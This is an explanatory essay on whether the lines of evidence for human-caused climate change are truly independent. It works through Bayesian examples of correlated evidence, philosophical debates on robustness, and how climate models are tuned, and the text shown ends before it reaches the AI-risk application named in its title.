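# Hidden dependencies among the lines of evidence for climate change, and what they imply for counting AI risk arguments

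## What are the lines of evidence for human-caused warming, and who calls them independent?

Human-caused global warming is the rise in Earth's average temperature that results from human activity, mainly burning coal, oil and gas. The case for it rests on several lines of evidence, which are bodies of data and inference that can be described separately. Defenders of the case often add that the lines are independent, so a mistake in one would not undermine the others. Philosophers and climate scientists have pointed out that some of the lines share data, computer code or assumptions. Whether that matters depends on which lines overlap and what people use them to support.

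Most of the claims at issue appear in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Program set up in 1988. Volunteer scientists assess the published literature every five to seven years for the IPCC, which does no research of its own. The fifth assessment of the physical science came out in 2013 and the sixth in 2021.

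### The lines

There is no official list of the lines of evidence. In the preface to its 2021 report, the IPCC named observations, information about past climates, understanding of what drives the climate, and modelling. A slightly finer division gives six lines: thermometer records, radiation physics, past climates, the present energy budget, climate models and fingerprint studies.

Thermometers supply the instrumental record, which has been near-global since about 1850. Research teams calculate the global figure from around a billion local readings. *Climate Science* (Parker 2024) describes how they discard obvious errors, correct for stations that moved and ships that changed the buckets they used to collect sea water, convert each reading to a deviation from the local average, and average the deviations over a grid. *Framing, Context and Methods* (Chen, Rojas and colleagues), the opening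 chapter of the 2021 report, puts the warming between 1850–1900 and 2011–2020 at 1.09 °C, with an uncertainty range of 0.95 to 1.20 °C.

Radiation physics gives a reason to expect human-caused warming. Carbon dioxide lets sunlight through and absorbs part of the heat that the surface radiates back. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius used this to predict, decades before digital computers existed, that burning fossil fuels would warm the planet. The concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose from about 286 parts per million in 1850 to 410 in 2019.

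To study climates from before the thermometer, researchers infer past temperature from proxies, which are natural archives such as tree rings, corals and marine shells. Each proxy needs calibration, which means working out how a measurement such as ring width relates to temperature. Researchers do this either in the laboratory or by comparing the proxy with thermometer readings from years that have both. Ice cores hold bubbles of ancient air, in which researchers can measure carbon dioxide directly. According to Chen and colleagues, its concentration stayed between 174 and 300 parts per million for 800,000 years before industrialisation, while global temperature varied between roughly 6 °C below and 1 °C above its 1850–1900 level.

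The present energy budget is the balance between the sunlight Earth absorbs and the heat it sends back to space. Earth now absorbs more energy than it sends out, and most of the surplus goes into the ocean, which gained between 0.28 and 0.55 yottajoules from 1971 to 2018 (a yottajoule is 10²⁴ joules). Because of this imbalance, some further warming would follow even if greenhouse gas concentrations stopped rising.

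Climate models and fingerprint studies take longer to explain, and much of the dispute over independence concerns them.

### How a climate model works

A climate model is a computer simulation of the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice. It divides the atmosphere into boxes, typically about 100 km across, and treats the ocean and land in a similar way. For each box, it calculates how temperature, pressure and wind will change over the next few minutes or hours, given conditions in that box and its neighbours. It then repeats the calculation until it has covered a decade or a century. The core equations come from fluid dynamics and thermodynamics.

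Models cannot calculate clouds this way because the processes that form them are smaller than a box. Modellers instead use a simplified formula to estimate the effect of clouds from the average conditions in the box, which is called parameterisation. These formulas contain numbers that observations constrain only loosely. Modellers tune some of these numbers, which means adjusting them until the model's output matches chosen observations.

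Scientists need models partly because they have only one Earth and cannot run controlled experiments on it. Parker takes from the meteorologist Ed Lorenz the idea of the model as a bookkeeping device. Researchers use it to add up the effects of a proposed cause, including those that offset each other, and check whether the cause is big enough to explain the warming. When they let only the sun, volcanoes and the climate's own fluctuations vary, the simulated temperatures fall far short of the observed warming. When they add greenhouse gases and other human influences, the simulations roughly match it. Parker cautions that a match makes a causal hypothesis quantitatively plausible but does not rule out every other combination of causes that might have matched as well.

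A fingerprint is the pattern of change in space and time that a given cause should produce. Extra greenhouse gas should warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere above it, whereas a brighter sun should warm both. The IPCC reports that the lower atmosphere has warmed and the stratosphere has cooled. It also reports that nights are warming faster than days, which again fits greenhouse gases better than natural causes. Researchers use a formal version of this reasoning as part of attribution, which means estimating how much of an observed change each cause produced. They simulate a fingerprint for each cause with climate models, find the weighted sum of fingerprints that best fits the observations, and use the weights to estimate how much each cause contributed.

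A forcing is an imposed change in Earth's energy balance, measured in watts per square metre. Greenhouse gases exert a warming forcing. Aerosols are fine particles that come from burning fuel, among other sources. They mostly reflect sunlight or brighten clouds, so their forcing is mainly a cooling one, but its size is uncertain. Climate sensitivity is the eventual global warming, in degrees, from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Scientists can't determine it directly from the temperature record because carbon dioxide has not yet doubled, the ocean is still warming in response to the increase so far, and aerosols have offset an unknown share of the greenhouse warming. High sensitivity with strong aerosol cooling would produce about the same twentieth-century warming as low sensitivity with weak aerosol cooling.

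### Three conclusions

"The evidence for climate change" is a loose phrase, and it covers at least three conclusions of unequal strength.

The world has warmed since the late nineteenth century. The IPCC called this certain in its fifth assessment, and hardly anyone in the scientific literature contests it.

Most of the warming since 1950 is human-caused. In 2013 the IPCC judged this "extremely likely". In 2021 it called human-induced warming "unequivocal" and, as Parker reports, put the human contribution since the late nineteenth century at 0.8 to 1.3 °C, a range that includes the total observed warming. It estimated that greenhouse gases alone caused 1.0 to 2.0 °C of warming and that aerosols offset part of this.

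The IPCC (2021) gave a best estimate of 3 °C for climate sensitivity, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. Because this conclusion is about a quantity, an error that would be harmless to the other two conclusions could shift it by half a degree.

A dependence between lines can damage one of these and leave another untouched. Suppose that modellers had tuned every climate model to reproduce the warming of the past century. The match between models and thermometers would then be weak evidence about causes, and any estimate of sensitivity that relied on the match would need to be rechecked, but the thermometer readings would be unaffected. A fault in the thermometers would have wider effects, because studies that explain the warming, or infer sensitivity from it, start from its measured size. The Berkeley Earth project, started by people with doubts about the existing temperature records, looked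 for such a fault by comparing well-sited weather stations with stations near buildings and paving. It found no statistically significant difference in the rate of warming.

### What "likely" and "high confidence" mean

The IPCC uses two scales, and they measure different things. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out both. Confidence is qualitative. A team of authors rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, rates the agreement as low, medium or high, and from the two arrives at one of five levels between very low and very high confidence. None of these levels stands for a probability. Likelihood words do:

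| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | more than 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The upper ranges overlap, so a "likely" outcome may have a probability of 70% or 99%. The words reflect judgement as well as statistics. For the warming from greenhouse gases, the 2021 report used the smallest range that covered the results of three attribution studies, each of which gave a 90% interval. It called the combined range only "likely", to allow for sources of error that the studies had not fully captured.

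In explaining the confidence scale, Mastrandrea and colleagues write that evidence is generally most robust when there are "multiple, consistent independent lines of high-quality evidence". They do not define "independent" or offer a test for it. They do warn about a different sort of dependence, in which experts in a group tend to converge on one view and grow overconfident in it, and they suggest that each author write down a private estimate before the discussion starts.

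### Who calls the lines independent

In 1840 the English philosopher William Whewell described a "consilience of inductions", which occurs when a generalisation from one class of facts coincides with a generalisation from a different class. Whewell took this as a test of whether the theory that unites them is true. Scientific American's *Why Climate Skeptics Are Wrong* defends the climate consensus to a popular audience on the same grounds, describing inductions that converge "independently but in conjunction".

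The best-known scholarly version is by Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2007), she reported that none of 928 abstracts on global climate change from 1993 to 2003 had refuted the consensus, and then asked how anyone could know that the consensus was not mistaken. Part of her answer is consilience. She argues that scientists, like prosecutors, look for "independent lines of evidence that hold together", and that climate science has them, since thermometers, tree rings, ice cores, boreholes and corals all indicate warming. She adds that climate models are only "one line of evidence among many", so a person could reject every model and still accept the consensus.

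Everything on Oreskes's list bears on the first conclusion, that the world has warmed. For the human cause, she relies mainly on predictions that came true. One is Arrhenius's, made without computers. Another is the climatologist Suki Manabe's 1980 prediction that warming would be strongest near the poles. Oreskes presents it as a deduction from theory, but the 1980 paper she cites reports the behaviour of a climate model, so anyone who rejected all models would have to reject at least that version of the prediction. She acknowledges that adjusting a model until it fits the past, which she calls calibration, can make it "refutation-proof", and that a large set of model runs could all be wrong together because they are "variations on a theme".

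The IPCC itself calls the lines of evidence independent. Chen and colleagues attribute the robustness of its assessments to combining "multiple lines of independent evidence". The IPCC does not always include the word "independent", and wrote only "multiple lines of evidence" when it stated its range for climate sensitivity.

Individual studies make narrower claims of independence, which are easier to check. "Independent confirmation of global land warming without the use of station temperatures", published in 2013, describes a reconstruction of past weather. It was made by feeding a weather forecasting model air pressure readings, sea surface temperatures and some facts about the atmosphere, but no thermometer readings from land. Parker notes that the land warming in the result was quite similar to the warming in the standard records. Because the reconstruction is independent of the land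 stations, this is good evidence against a bias in them. But the reconstruction depends on the sea surface temperatures and would not expose an error in them, so a claim that two sources are independent needs to specify which error they don't share.

Parker, who accepts the main attribution findings, gives "complex interdependencies among the data and models" as one reason why the IPCC does not use a formula to combine the evidence on causes. Critics have raised three suspicions. Modellers may have tuned their models to the same warming that they then use the models to explain. Proxies may agree with thermometers because researchers calibrated them against thermometers. And lines of evidence that look separate may rest on shared assumptions. For example, attribution studies take both their fingerprints and their estimates of natural variability from climate models, and several estimates of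 climate sensitivity depend on the same uncertain figure for aerosol forcing.

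## How much does agreement count when the sources share an assumption?

Suppose three methods all indicate that a hypothesis is true. Their agreement may be strong evidence if the methods are independent, but it may add little to the result of any one of them if all three rest on the same doubtful assumption. We can calculate the difference using probability theory if we estimate how reliable each method is and how likely the assumption is to be true.

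### When likelihood ratios multiply

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. To update on the evidence, you multiply the odds on the hypothesis by this ratio. Someone who starts at even odds and receives evidence with a ratio of 3 ends at odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%.

With two pieces of evidence, it is tempting to multiply by both ratios. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, set out when this is correct. The two reports have to be conditionally independent: once you fix whether the hypothesis is true, one report tells you nothing more about the other. For a hypothesis H and reports E₁ and E₂, this means two equations:

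P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H)

P(E₁ and E₂ | not H) = P(E₁ | not H) × P(E₂ | not H)

Dividing the first by the second shows that the combined ratio is the product of the separate ones.

Conditionally independent reports can still be strongly correlated. Stegenga and Menon borrow the example of a newspaper and a radio station that cover the same baseball game. Their reports will usually match because both depend on who won, and that kind of match makes them useful. Correlation is a problem when it remains after you fix the result of the game, as it would if both reporters had copied the same agency story.

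The second equation is harder to satisfy because, if the hypothesis is false, something else must explain the reports, and whatever explains one may well explain the other. Stegenga and Menon find this point compelling and credit it to Schupbach, whose own account of robustness is based on explanation instead of probabilistic independence.

Whether two sources are independent also depends on the hypothesis. Two thermometers side by side at an airport, each with its own small random errors, give independent evidence about the temperature at that spot, but not about the temperature of the surrounding region, because heat from the runway would raise both readings.

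### A worked example

Suppose that several lines of evidence each give a yes or a no on some hypothesis, and that all rely on one assumption. The assumption holds with probability 0.8, whether or not the hypothesis is true. If it holds, each line gives a yes with probability 0.9 when the hypothesis is true and 0.18 when it is false, and the lines err independently. If the assumption fails, every line gives a yes regardless.

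For a single line, the probability of a yes is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.92 if the hypothesis is true and 0.8 × 0.18 + 0.2 = 0.344 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.92/0.344, or 2.67. Someone who treated three such lines as independent would cube this ratio and get 19.1. But the assumption fails for all three lines or for none, so only the 0.9 and the 0.18 should be cubed. Three yeses have probability 0.8 × 0.9³ + 0.2 = 0.783 if the hypothesis is true and 0.8 × 0.18³ + 0.2 = 0.205 if it is false, which gives a ratio of 3.83.

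| Lines, all giving a yes | Ratio if treated as independent | True ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 7.15 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 19.1 | 3.83 |
| 4 | 51.2 | 3.61 |
| 10 | about 18,700 | 2.39 |

From even odds, three lines treated as independent would raise the probability of the hypothesis to 95%. The correct figure is 79%.

Support for the hypothesis falls after the third line, even though every line gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts. If the hypothesis is false, three yeses are very unlikely from working lines, so the assumption has almost certainly failed and a fourth yes is nearly guaranteed, with a probability of 0.98. If the hypothesis is true, the lines are probably working, but a working line still misses one time in ten, so the probability of a fourth yes is 0.93. Because the fourth yes is slightly more probable if the hypothesis is false, it slightly weakens the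 support. With ten lines, unanimous agreement supports the hypothesis less than a single yes would on its own.

A single no would prove that the assumption holds, because every source would say yes if it failed. Three yeses and a no therefore have a ratio of 15.2, about four times that of four yeses. Few real assumptions would produce a yes every time they failed, but some disagreement among sources can still be reassuring, because it shows that they could disagree.

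Finding a line of evidence that relies on a different assumption and testing the shared assumption directly are both better ways to add support than collecting more lines of the same kind. A single line that relies on a different assumption, as weak as the others, would raise the ratio from 3.83 to 10.2. If a test raised the probability of the shared assumption from 0.8 to 0.95, the same three yeses would have a ratio of 13.4.

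This depends on which way a failed assumption would push the results. If failure made every line of evidence give a no, even one yes would show that the assumption held, and three yeses would have a ratio of 125. Someone who finds a shared assumption therefore still has to work out what the results would have been if it were wrong.

### What an average of correlated estimates is worth

Many scientific results are numbers and not yes-or-no answers, and researchers often average them. Suppose that n estimates have errors of the same typical size, with variance σ², and that the errors of any two have the same correlation r. The variance of the average is then σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. An average of m independent estimates would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of estimates:

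effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If 30 equally precise estimates have a correlation of r between every pair, their average is as precise as the average of 7.7 independent estimates when r is 0.1, and of only 1.9 when r is 0.5. This effective number approaches 1/r as more estimates are added, but never exceeds it. When r is 0.5, going from 30 estimates to 60 raises it from 1.94 to 1.97.

An extra estimate never does harm here because the formula assumes that r is known. The fourth yes does harm in the worked example because nobody knows whether the shared assumption has failed, and the agreement is a sign that it has.

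The r in the formula is the correlation between errors, and nobody can observe errors without knowing the true value. Researchers who combine estimates of an unknown quantity such as climate sensitivity therefore have to judge r from how the methods work. They can't infer it from the spread of the results, because estimates with strongly correlated errors cluster tightly even when they are all far from the truth.

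### Robustness and its illusory form

The standard defence of agreement as a guide to truth is Wimsatt's *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981). Robustness is agreement on a result across different models, methods or data. Wimsatt thinks scientists use it to tell real things from artefacts of a particular method. They derive or measure something in several independent ways, look for what stays the same, work out the conditions under which it does, and explain the cases where it does not.

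He supports this with a calculation from reliability engineering. An argument with m steps, each with probability p of being wrong, succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. If m separate routes lead to the conclusion and any one is enough, they all fail with probability pᵐ. With p at 0.1, a three-step argument fails 27% of the time, while three separate routes all fail 0.1% of the time. Separate support also limits the damage from a mistake, because an error spreads through the results that depend on it only until it reaches one that has other support. Defenders of the climate case claim this benefit for independent lines of evidence.

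The value of agreement depends on the routes failing separately. Wimsatt requires them to be at least partially independent, and he calls the result of wrongly presuming independence "illusory robustness". If every route depends on an assumption that has a 0.2 chance of being false, the chance that they all fail is at least 0.2, however many routes there are.

Stegenga and Menon describe how cell biologists in the 1950s and 1960s believed they had found a new structure inside bacteria, which one of them, Fitz-James, named the mesosome. He had fixed the bacteria by several techniques, looked at them through both light and electron microscopes, and seemed to find mesosomes in living bacteria with a special stain. Others spent years trying to discover what mesosomes did. Partly because of new ways of fixing bacteria, most scientists eventually concluded that the structures were artefacts. According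 to Stegenga and Menon, the apparently varied evidence had relied on a shared technique for preparing the samples.

Their other case dates from 1944, when Avery, MacLeod and McCarty reported six kinds of evidence that DNA carries inherited traits between certain bacteria. They ran all six tests on material purified in the same way. Critics replied that the material could contain up to 5% protein without the chemical tests of the time detecting it, and that the protein might be carrying the traits. The critics were right that the six tests shared a weak point, but in this case the conclusion was true. Similarly, the three lines in the worked example still favour the hypothesis, by 3.83 to 1. Finding a shared assumption is a reason to be less confident in a conclusion, but showing that the conclusion is false takes further evidence.

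Stegenga and Menon doubt that any two methods have entirely separate theoretical backgrounds. They do not think this matters if the shared part is as secure as wave optics, which can be treated as certain and left out of the calculation. That is reasonable for wave optics, but even slight doubt about a shared assumption can weaken the evidence considerably. In the worked example, the three yeses have a likelihood ratio of 125 if the shared assumption is certain, but 46 if it is 99% likely to be true.

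### Different methods can still mislead together

Many philosophers have judged whether methods are independent by their physical or theoretical basis. On this view, two microscopes are independent if they work by unrelated physical processes. Stegenga and Menon call this ontic independence and argue that it is not enough. A second piece of supporting evidence is guaranteed to add support if it is conditionally independent of the first, both if the hypothesis is true and if it is false.

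They illustrate the gap with a murder. Half of the suspects are from La Jolla, California, and the murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood at the scene. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% and 40% of the others, so either clue alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 33%. The tests for hair and blood share no doubtful assumption. The dependence comes from how the two traits are distributed among the suspects.

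Stegenga and Menon admit that the case is contrived and do not claim that such cases are common in science, but it still shows that using different instruments does not prove independence. Their preferred condition, conditional independence, is also hard to verify in practice. A researcher would have to know how often two methods err together, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false, and in a complicated field that information rarely exists. Stegenga and Menon add that conditional independence guarantees only some gain in support, which may be far less than people have in mind when they say that such agreement would otherwise be a miracle.

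### When the same source twice beats two different ones

So far, variety has helped whenever the sources were worth using. What philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis is the general claim that more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) describes exceptions to it.

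In their model, an instrument is either fully reliable and always gives the right answer, or fully unreliable and gives a yes at random with some fixed probability a. The user does not know which it is, and gives it a probability r of being reliable. Whether it is better to get a second yes from the same instrument or from a new one depends on a and r. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau 2013) works through a simplified version of the model, in which the same instrument is better whenever (1 − a)(1 − r) is greater than 0.5.

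If an instrument has a 20% chance of working (r = 0.2) and a useless one gives a yes 10% of the time (a = 0.1), two yeses from different instruments have a likelihood ratio of 12.25, while two from the same instrument have a ratio of 26. A useless instrument would give two yeses in a row only once in a hundred times, so the repetition is good evidence that the instrument works, in which case both answers are right.

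Claveau objects that unreliable sources in science are rarely like this. If an economist computes a correlation from unsuitable data and then runs the same command again, the results will match, but the match is no evidence that the data were suitable. He also gives the real case of OPERA, a collaboration that announced in 2011 that it had measured neutrinos travelling faster than light. Physicists suspected a hidden bias in the set-up, and a repeat with the same set-up would not have persuaded them, since the bias would have recurred. A second experiment, ICARUS, used the same beam but its own detector, so it could expose a fault in OPERA's detector but not one in the beam.

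When Claveau replaces the random instrument with a biased one, which always gives a yes or always gives a no, the exceptions disappear. With the numbers above, two yeses from the same instrument have a ratio of 3.5, the same as one yes, while two from different instruments still have a ratio of 12.25. The biased instrument is the better model for most of the dependencies in climate science, because a wrong formula for clouds will be wrong again the next time someone runs the simulation.

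The worked example has the same kind of bias, but even its working lines of evidence are sometimes wrong, so a second yes helps by making a chance error less likely. After that, the growing suspicion that the shared assumption has failed outweighs any further gain from agreement.

Claveau then considers sources that are partly independent, as most are, and again finds exceptions. In some cases more independence means less support, and in some a second yes even lowers the support that the first one gave. This can happen because someone who already thinks that both sources are probably biased towards a yes takes the second yes as a sign that they are. But it happens only if each source has less than an 18% chance of being reliable. Claveau suggests that one could read the result as a warning against very weak sources instead of a refutation of the thesis.

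Even these exceptions are in dispute. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, argues that Claveau's measure of partial independence is inconsistent in two ways, and that the exceptions vanish under a more natural measure. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) criticizes both earlier models for the simplifying assumption that an unreliable instrument provides no relevant information. Many biased instruments do provide some. A thermometer that reads two degrees too high is still useful to anyone who knows the size of the error, and Claveau acknowledges that his model leaves out such cases.

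These results are no reason to prefer dependent evidence in ordinary scientific work. Dependent evidence can be stronger only if the sources fail at random or hardly anyone would trust them. For moderately trustworthy sources with a repeatable bias, evidence with separate assumptions is much stronger. In the worked example, three lines with separate assumptions would have a ratio of 19.1 instead of 3.83.

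### Is agreement among models evidence at all?

Each yes in these examples comes from an observation or an experiment. Agreement among theoretical models raises a different problem, because modellers derive their results from assumptions. The biologist Richard Levins wrote in 1966 that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". He meant that if several models with different false simplifications lead to the same result, the result probably does not depend on any of those simplifications.

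Orzack and Sober argued in 1993 that deriving a result from several sets of assumptions produces no new evidence, so it cannot affect how well the evidence confirms the result. Lehtinen (2016), in *Allocating confirmation with derivational robustness*, accepts this for direct evidence, meaning observations of what the result describes. He argues that agreement can still matter indirectly, by showing which parts of a model are responsible for its successes and failures.

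His example is a simplified climate model that predicts future warming. It matches past global temperature, but its Arctic summer sea ice melts more slowly than the real ice did, as it did in the models in the IPCC's 2007 report. It's unclear how much this error should count against the predicted warming, because nobody knows which of the model's assumptions produce which result. Suppose a second model, which doesn't treat sea ice the same way, predicts the same warming. This shows that the first model's treatment of sea ice isn't responsible for the prediction, but in Lehtinen's analysis it does not yet raise the support for the prediction. Modellers also need to show that this treatment caused the error in the ice, and that the assumptions behind the match with past temperature also produce the future warming. If they can show both, the match supports the prediction more strongly, and the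 error counts less against it.

Lehtinen (2017), in *Derivational Robustness and Indirect Confirmation*, describes another way agreement can help. If both models make the same prediction, and the second has matched observations the first was never tested against, those observations also count as evidence for the prediction.

Even on Lehtinen's account, agreement can leave the support for a result unchanged, or reduce it if the result turns out to depend on assumptions that produced failures and not on those that produced successes. An earlier, more general argument by Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, summarised in *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, is that each new derivation should increase confidence that the shared core of the models leads to the result. But this argument requires the models' simplifications to be independent of one another, and *The epistemic value of independent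 lies* replies that models cannot have the kind of probabilistic independence it needs.

Orzack and Sober's objection therefore succeeds against anyone who counts each agreeing model as a separate observation. Lehtinen shows that comparing models can still change what existing observations support, but the strength of that support comes only from the observations. In his example, much of the support comes from the model's match with past temperature, which is weaker evidence if modellers adjusted the model to produce it.

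## Are climate models tuned to the warming they are used to explain?

Some modelling groups tune their models to past warming and say so in print. Others do not look at past warming until the model is finished, and many fall in between. Modellers mostly tune to make the simulated Earth lose about as much energy as it receives, and matching past warming is rarely the main aim.

### What modellers adjust

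*The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) divides tuning into three stages. Modellers start with individual formulas, such as the one for clouds, and may compare a formula's output for a single column of air with a much more detailed simulation. They then combine the formulas into an atmosphere, an ocean and a land surface, and tune each separately, running the atmosphere with observed sea surface temperatures instead of a simulated ocean. Finally, they connect the parts and adjust the whole model.

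A model that absorbs more energy than it emits will warm up before anyone adds greenhouse gases. About 340 watts per square metre arrive from the sun, and an error of 1 watt per square metre in the balance typically shifts the global temperature by 0.5 to 1.5 °C. Modellers usually correct the balance by adjusting clouds, which cool the planet by about 20 watts per square metre, give or take several watts. They often change the speed at which ice crystals fall. If the crystals fall faster, less ice cloud remains, so the model absorbs more sunlight and loses more heat to space. Modellers look for a speed that brings both flows close to the observed values.

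In 2014, Hourdin and colleagues surveyed 23 modelling centres, and 22 reported adjusting parameters in this way. The energy balance at the top of the atmosphere was a decisive target for 70% of the centres, and average surface temperature for 26%. The temperature target is the level, not the rise over the century, and models often miss it. Schmidt, Bader and colleagues note in *Practice and philosophy of climate model tuning across six U.S. modeling centers* (2017) that simulated pre-industrial temperatures ranged from 12.0 to 14.8 °C, although scientists know the real value to within about half a degree. Those simulations came from the fifth phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which groups around the world run the same experiments. The third, fifth and sixth phases supplied simulations for the IPCC reports of 2007, 2013 and 2021.

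A model can meet these targets and still get past warming wrong. Golaz, Horowitz and Levy showed this in *Cloud tuning in a coupled climate model* (2013), using the CM3 model from the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL). They built two alternative versions by changing uncertain cloud settings while keeping the intended energy balance. All three versions had almost the same climate for 1981–2000, but the cooling that aerosols cause through clouds differed by up to 1.2 watts per square metre among them. As a result, they warmed by very different amounts over the twentieth century.

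One setting that affects simulated warming is the size at which cloud droplets start to turn into rain. The warmest version of GFDL's model matched the temperature record best, but Hourdin and colleagues point out that it needed a smaller droplet size than observations support. GFDL had already finalized the original version for CMIP, and that version warmed too little. Cloud settings do not always have such large effects. *Tuning the climate of a global model* (2012) compared three plausible tunings of a model from the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology and found that they changed its climate sensitivity less than expected.

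### How past warming can influence a model

A rough formula shows what a modeller would have to change to alter the simulated warming. Let F be the total forcing, f the extra energy that Earth loses to space for each degree of warming, and k the energy that the deep ocean takes up for each degree. Then:

warming ≈ F / (f + k)

Hourdin and colleagues give an average of about 2 watts per square metre per degree for f + k in climate models, and a forcing of about 1.7 watts per square metre in 2003. Dividing the forcing by f + k gives a warming of 0.85 °C. Climate sensitivity depends only on f, because the ocean eventually stops taking up heat. If doubling carbon dioxide exerts a forcing of 3.7 watts per square metre, sensitivity is 3.7/f.

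If f is 1.3 and k is 0.7, the model has a sensitivity of 2.8 °C and simulates 0.85 °C of past warming. Lowering f to 0.8 raises the sensitivity to 4.6 °C and the past warming to 1.13 °C. But if the modeller also makes aerosol cooling about 0.4 watts stronger, the past warming returns to 0.85 °C. The two models then produce the same past warming but will project different future warming, because greenhouse gases will keep building up and aerosols probably won't.

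Modellers can use this trade-off openly by adjusting the forcing or the sensitivity until the simulated warming fits. Hourdin and colleagues also describe less direct ways. A group may stop changing a sensitive parameter once the match is good, or choose whichever of two cloud formulas improves it.

A group can also leave a process out of its model. In *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model*, Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020) acknowledge that their group at the Max Planck Institute long saw little reason to include the complicated and uncertain effects of aerosols on clouds, because the model's simulation of past warming seemed reasonable without them. The temperature record therefore affected what the model contained even though nobody adjusted a number to fit it, so a list of tuned parameters would not reveal the record's influence.

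### Did modellers trade sensitivity against aerosols?

If many groups had used the trade-off, models with high sensitivity would tend to have weak total forcing. Jeffrey Kiehl reported this pattern in 2007, in *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity*. The total human-caused forcing differed by a factor of two across the models he studied, and it was lower in the more sensitive ones. Much of the difference came from aerosol forcing, which varied by a factor of three.

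Knutti (2008), in *Why are climate models reproducing the observed global surface warming so well?*, found the same pattern in the newer CMIP3 models, where sensitivity and forcing had a correlation of about −0.5. He thought the correlation was unlikely to be due to chance. He considered it plausible that modeling groups had chosen formulas and forcing data partly by how well the results matched observations.

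Knutti tested how much the correlation mattered by running a simpler climate model many times with different sensitivities and aerosol strengths. Selecting runs with a correlation of −0.5 narrowed the spread of simulated temperatures by only about 20% compared with no correlation. A correlation of −0.8 cut the spread in the twentieth century by more than half. The compensation in the CMIP3 models was therefore too weak to account for most of their agreement on past warming.

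Knutti was more concerned about what the models left out. Only 7 of the 23 CMIP3 models included the brightening of clouds by aerosols, and only 5 included a second effect of aerosols on clouds. When he made aerosol cooling 0.5 watts per square metre stronger in the simpler model, he had to raise the average sensitivity from 3.2 °C to 5.2 °C to match the observed warming again. With an extra 1 watt per square metre of cooling, the simulated warming fell to about half the observed warming.

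He concluded that total aerosol cooling was probably smaller than most aerosol models suggested. Otherwise, the match between the CMIP3 models and the record was partly spurious. But his argument for weak aerosol cooling relies on the observed warming, so the resulting estimate is not independent support for the models' account of that warming.

Knutti did not think this discredited the models. Modellers know how much the world has warmed and can't avoid being influenced by it, so he proposed treating past warming as one of the observations that constrain a model, rather than as an independent check on the finished model. Agreement with the record then shows only that the model and its assumed forcings give a consistent explanation of the warming. Whether data used this way can still count in a model's favour is a separate question.

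The evidence for compensation looks weaker in the next generation of models, CMIP5. Schmidt and colleagues, citing a 2013 analysis by Piers Forster and others, give correlations of 0.24 for CMIP3 and 0.19 for CMIP5, and consider both too low to show that modellers in general tuned one quantity against the other. These may be squared correlations, since the square of Knutti's −0.5 is 0.25. If so, the CMIP5 correlation is about −0.44, only slightly weaker than Knutti's.

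A correlation between sensitivity and forcing would not prove tuning. As Schmidt and colleagues point out, models that simulate past warming accurately have to combine high sensitivity with weak forcing or the reverse, whether or not anyone tuned them. Knutti suggested that the correlation could also have a physical cause, because the same cloud formulas partly determine both sensitivity and the aerosol effect, so changing them could shift both. The CMIP5 models differed considerably in how much they warmed over the twentieth century, which is better evidence against widespread tuning. They would have differed less if every group had rejected versions that did not fit the observed warming.

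### What the modelling centres report

In Hourdin and colleagues' survey, 35% of respondents rated past warming a very important or decisive target, while 30% said they would not consider it at all during development. The article describes the survey as collecting one answer from each of 23 centres, usually after several people had discussed it, but its main text attributes the percentages to "modelers". Centres seem more likely, since 8 out of 23 is 35% and 7 out of 23 is 30%, and Mauritsen and Roeckner also describe the respondents as centres.

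Only 21% of the centres used simulations of the twentieth century when adjusting parameters, so the 35% is not the share that adjust parameters until their model reproduces the twentieth century. The centres were attending a meeting about tuning, so they were not a random sample.

Schmidt and colleagues looked at six American centres in more detail, three of which had taken part in the survey. Gavin Schmidt, who works at NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies (GISS), announced the paper by writing that he was tired of explaining that "climate models don't tune to 20th Century temperature trends". The paper does report that none of the six used the temperature trend directly as a tuning target. But its account of each centre shows that several used the trend in other ways:

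| Centre | Use of past temperature trend | Limits on aerosol forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy | Present-day simulation must be warmer than the pre-industrial one | Cooling below 1.5 W/m² |
| GFDL | No direct use, but the ratio of forcing to sensitivity had to stay close to the previous model's | No separate limit; cooling came out at about 1.6 W/m² |
| NASA GISS | None | Effect on clouds preset to −1 W/m² in some simulations |
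| NASA Global Modeling and Assimilation Office | None | None |
| National Center for Atmospheric Research | A condition of success for an earlier model, but not an explicit tuning target | Cooling below about 1.5 W/m² |
| National Centers for Environmental Prediction | None | None |

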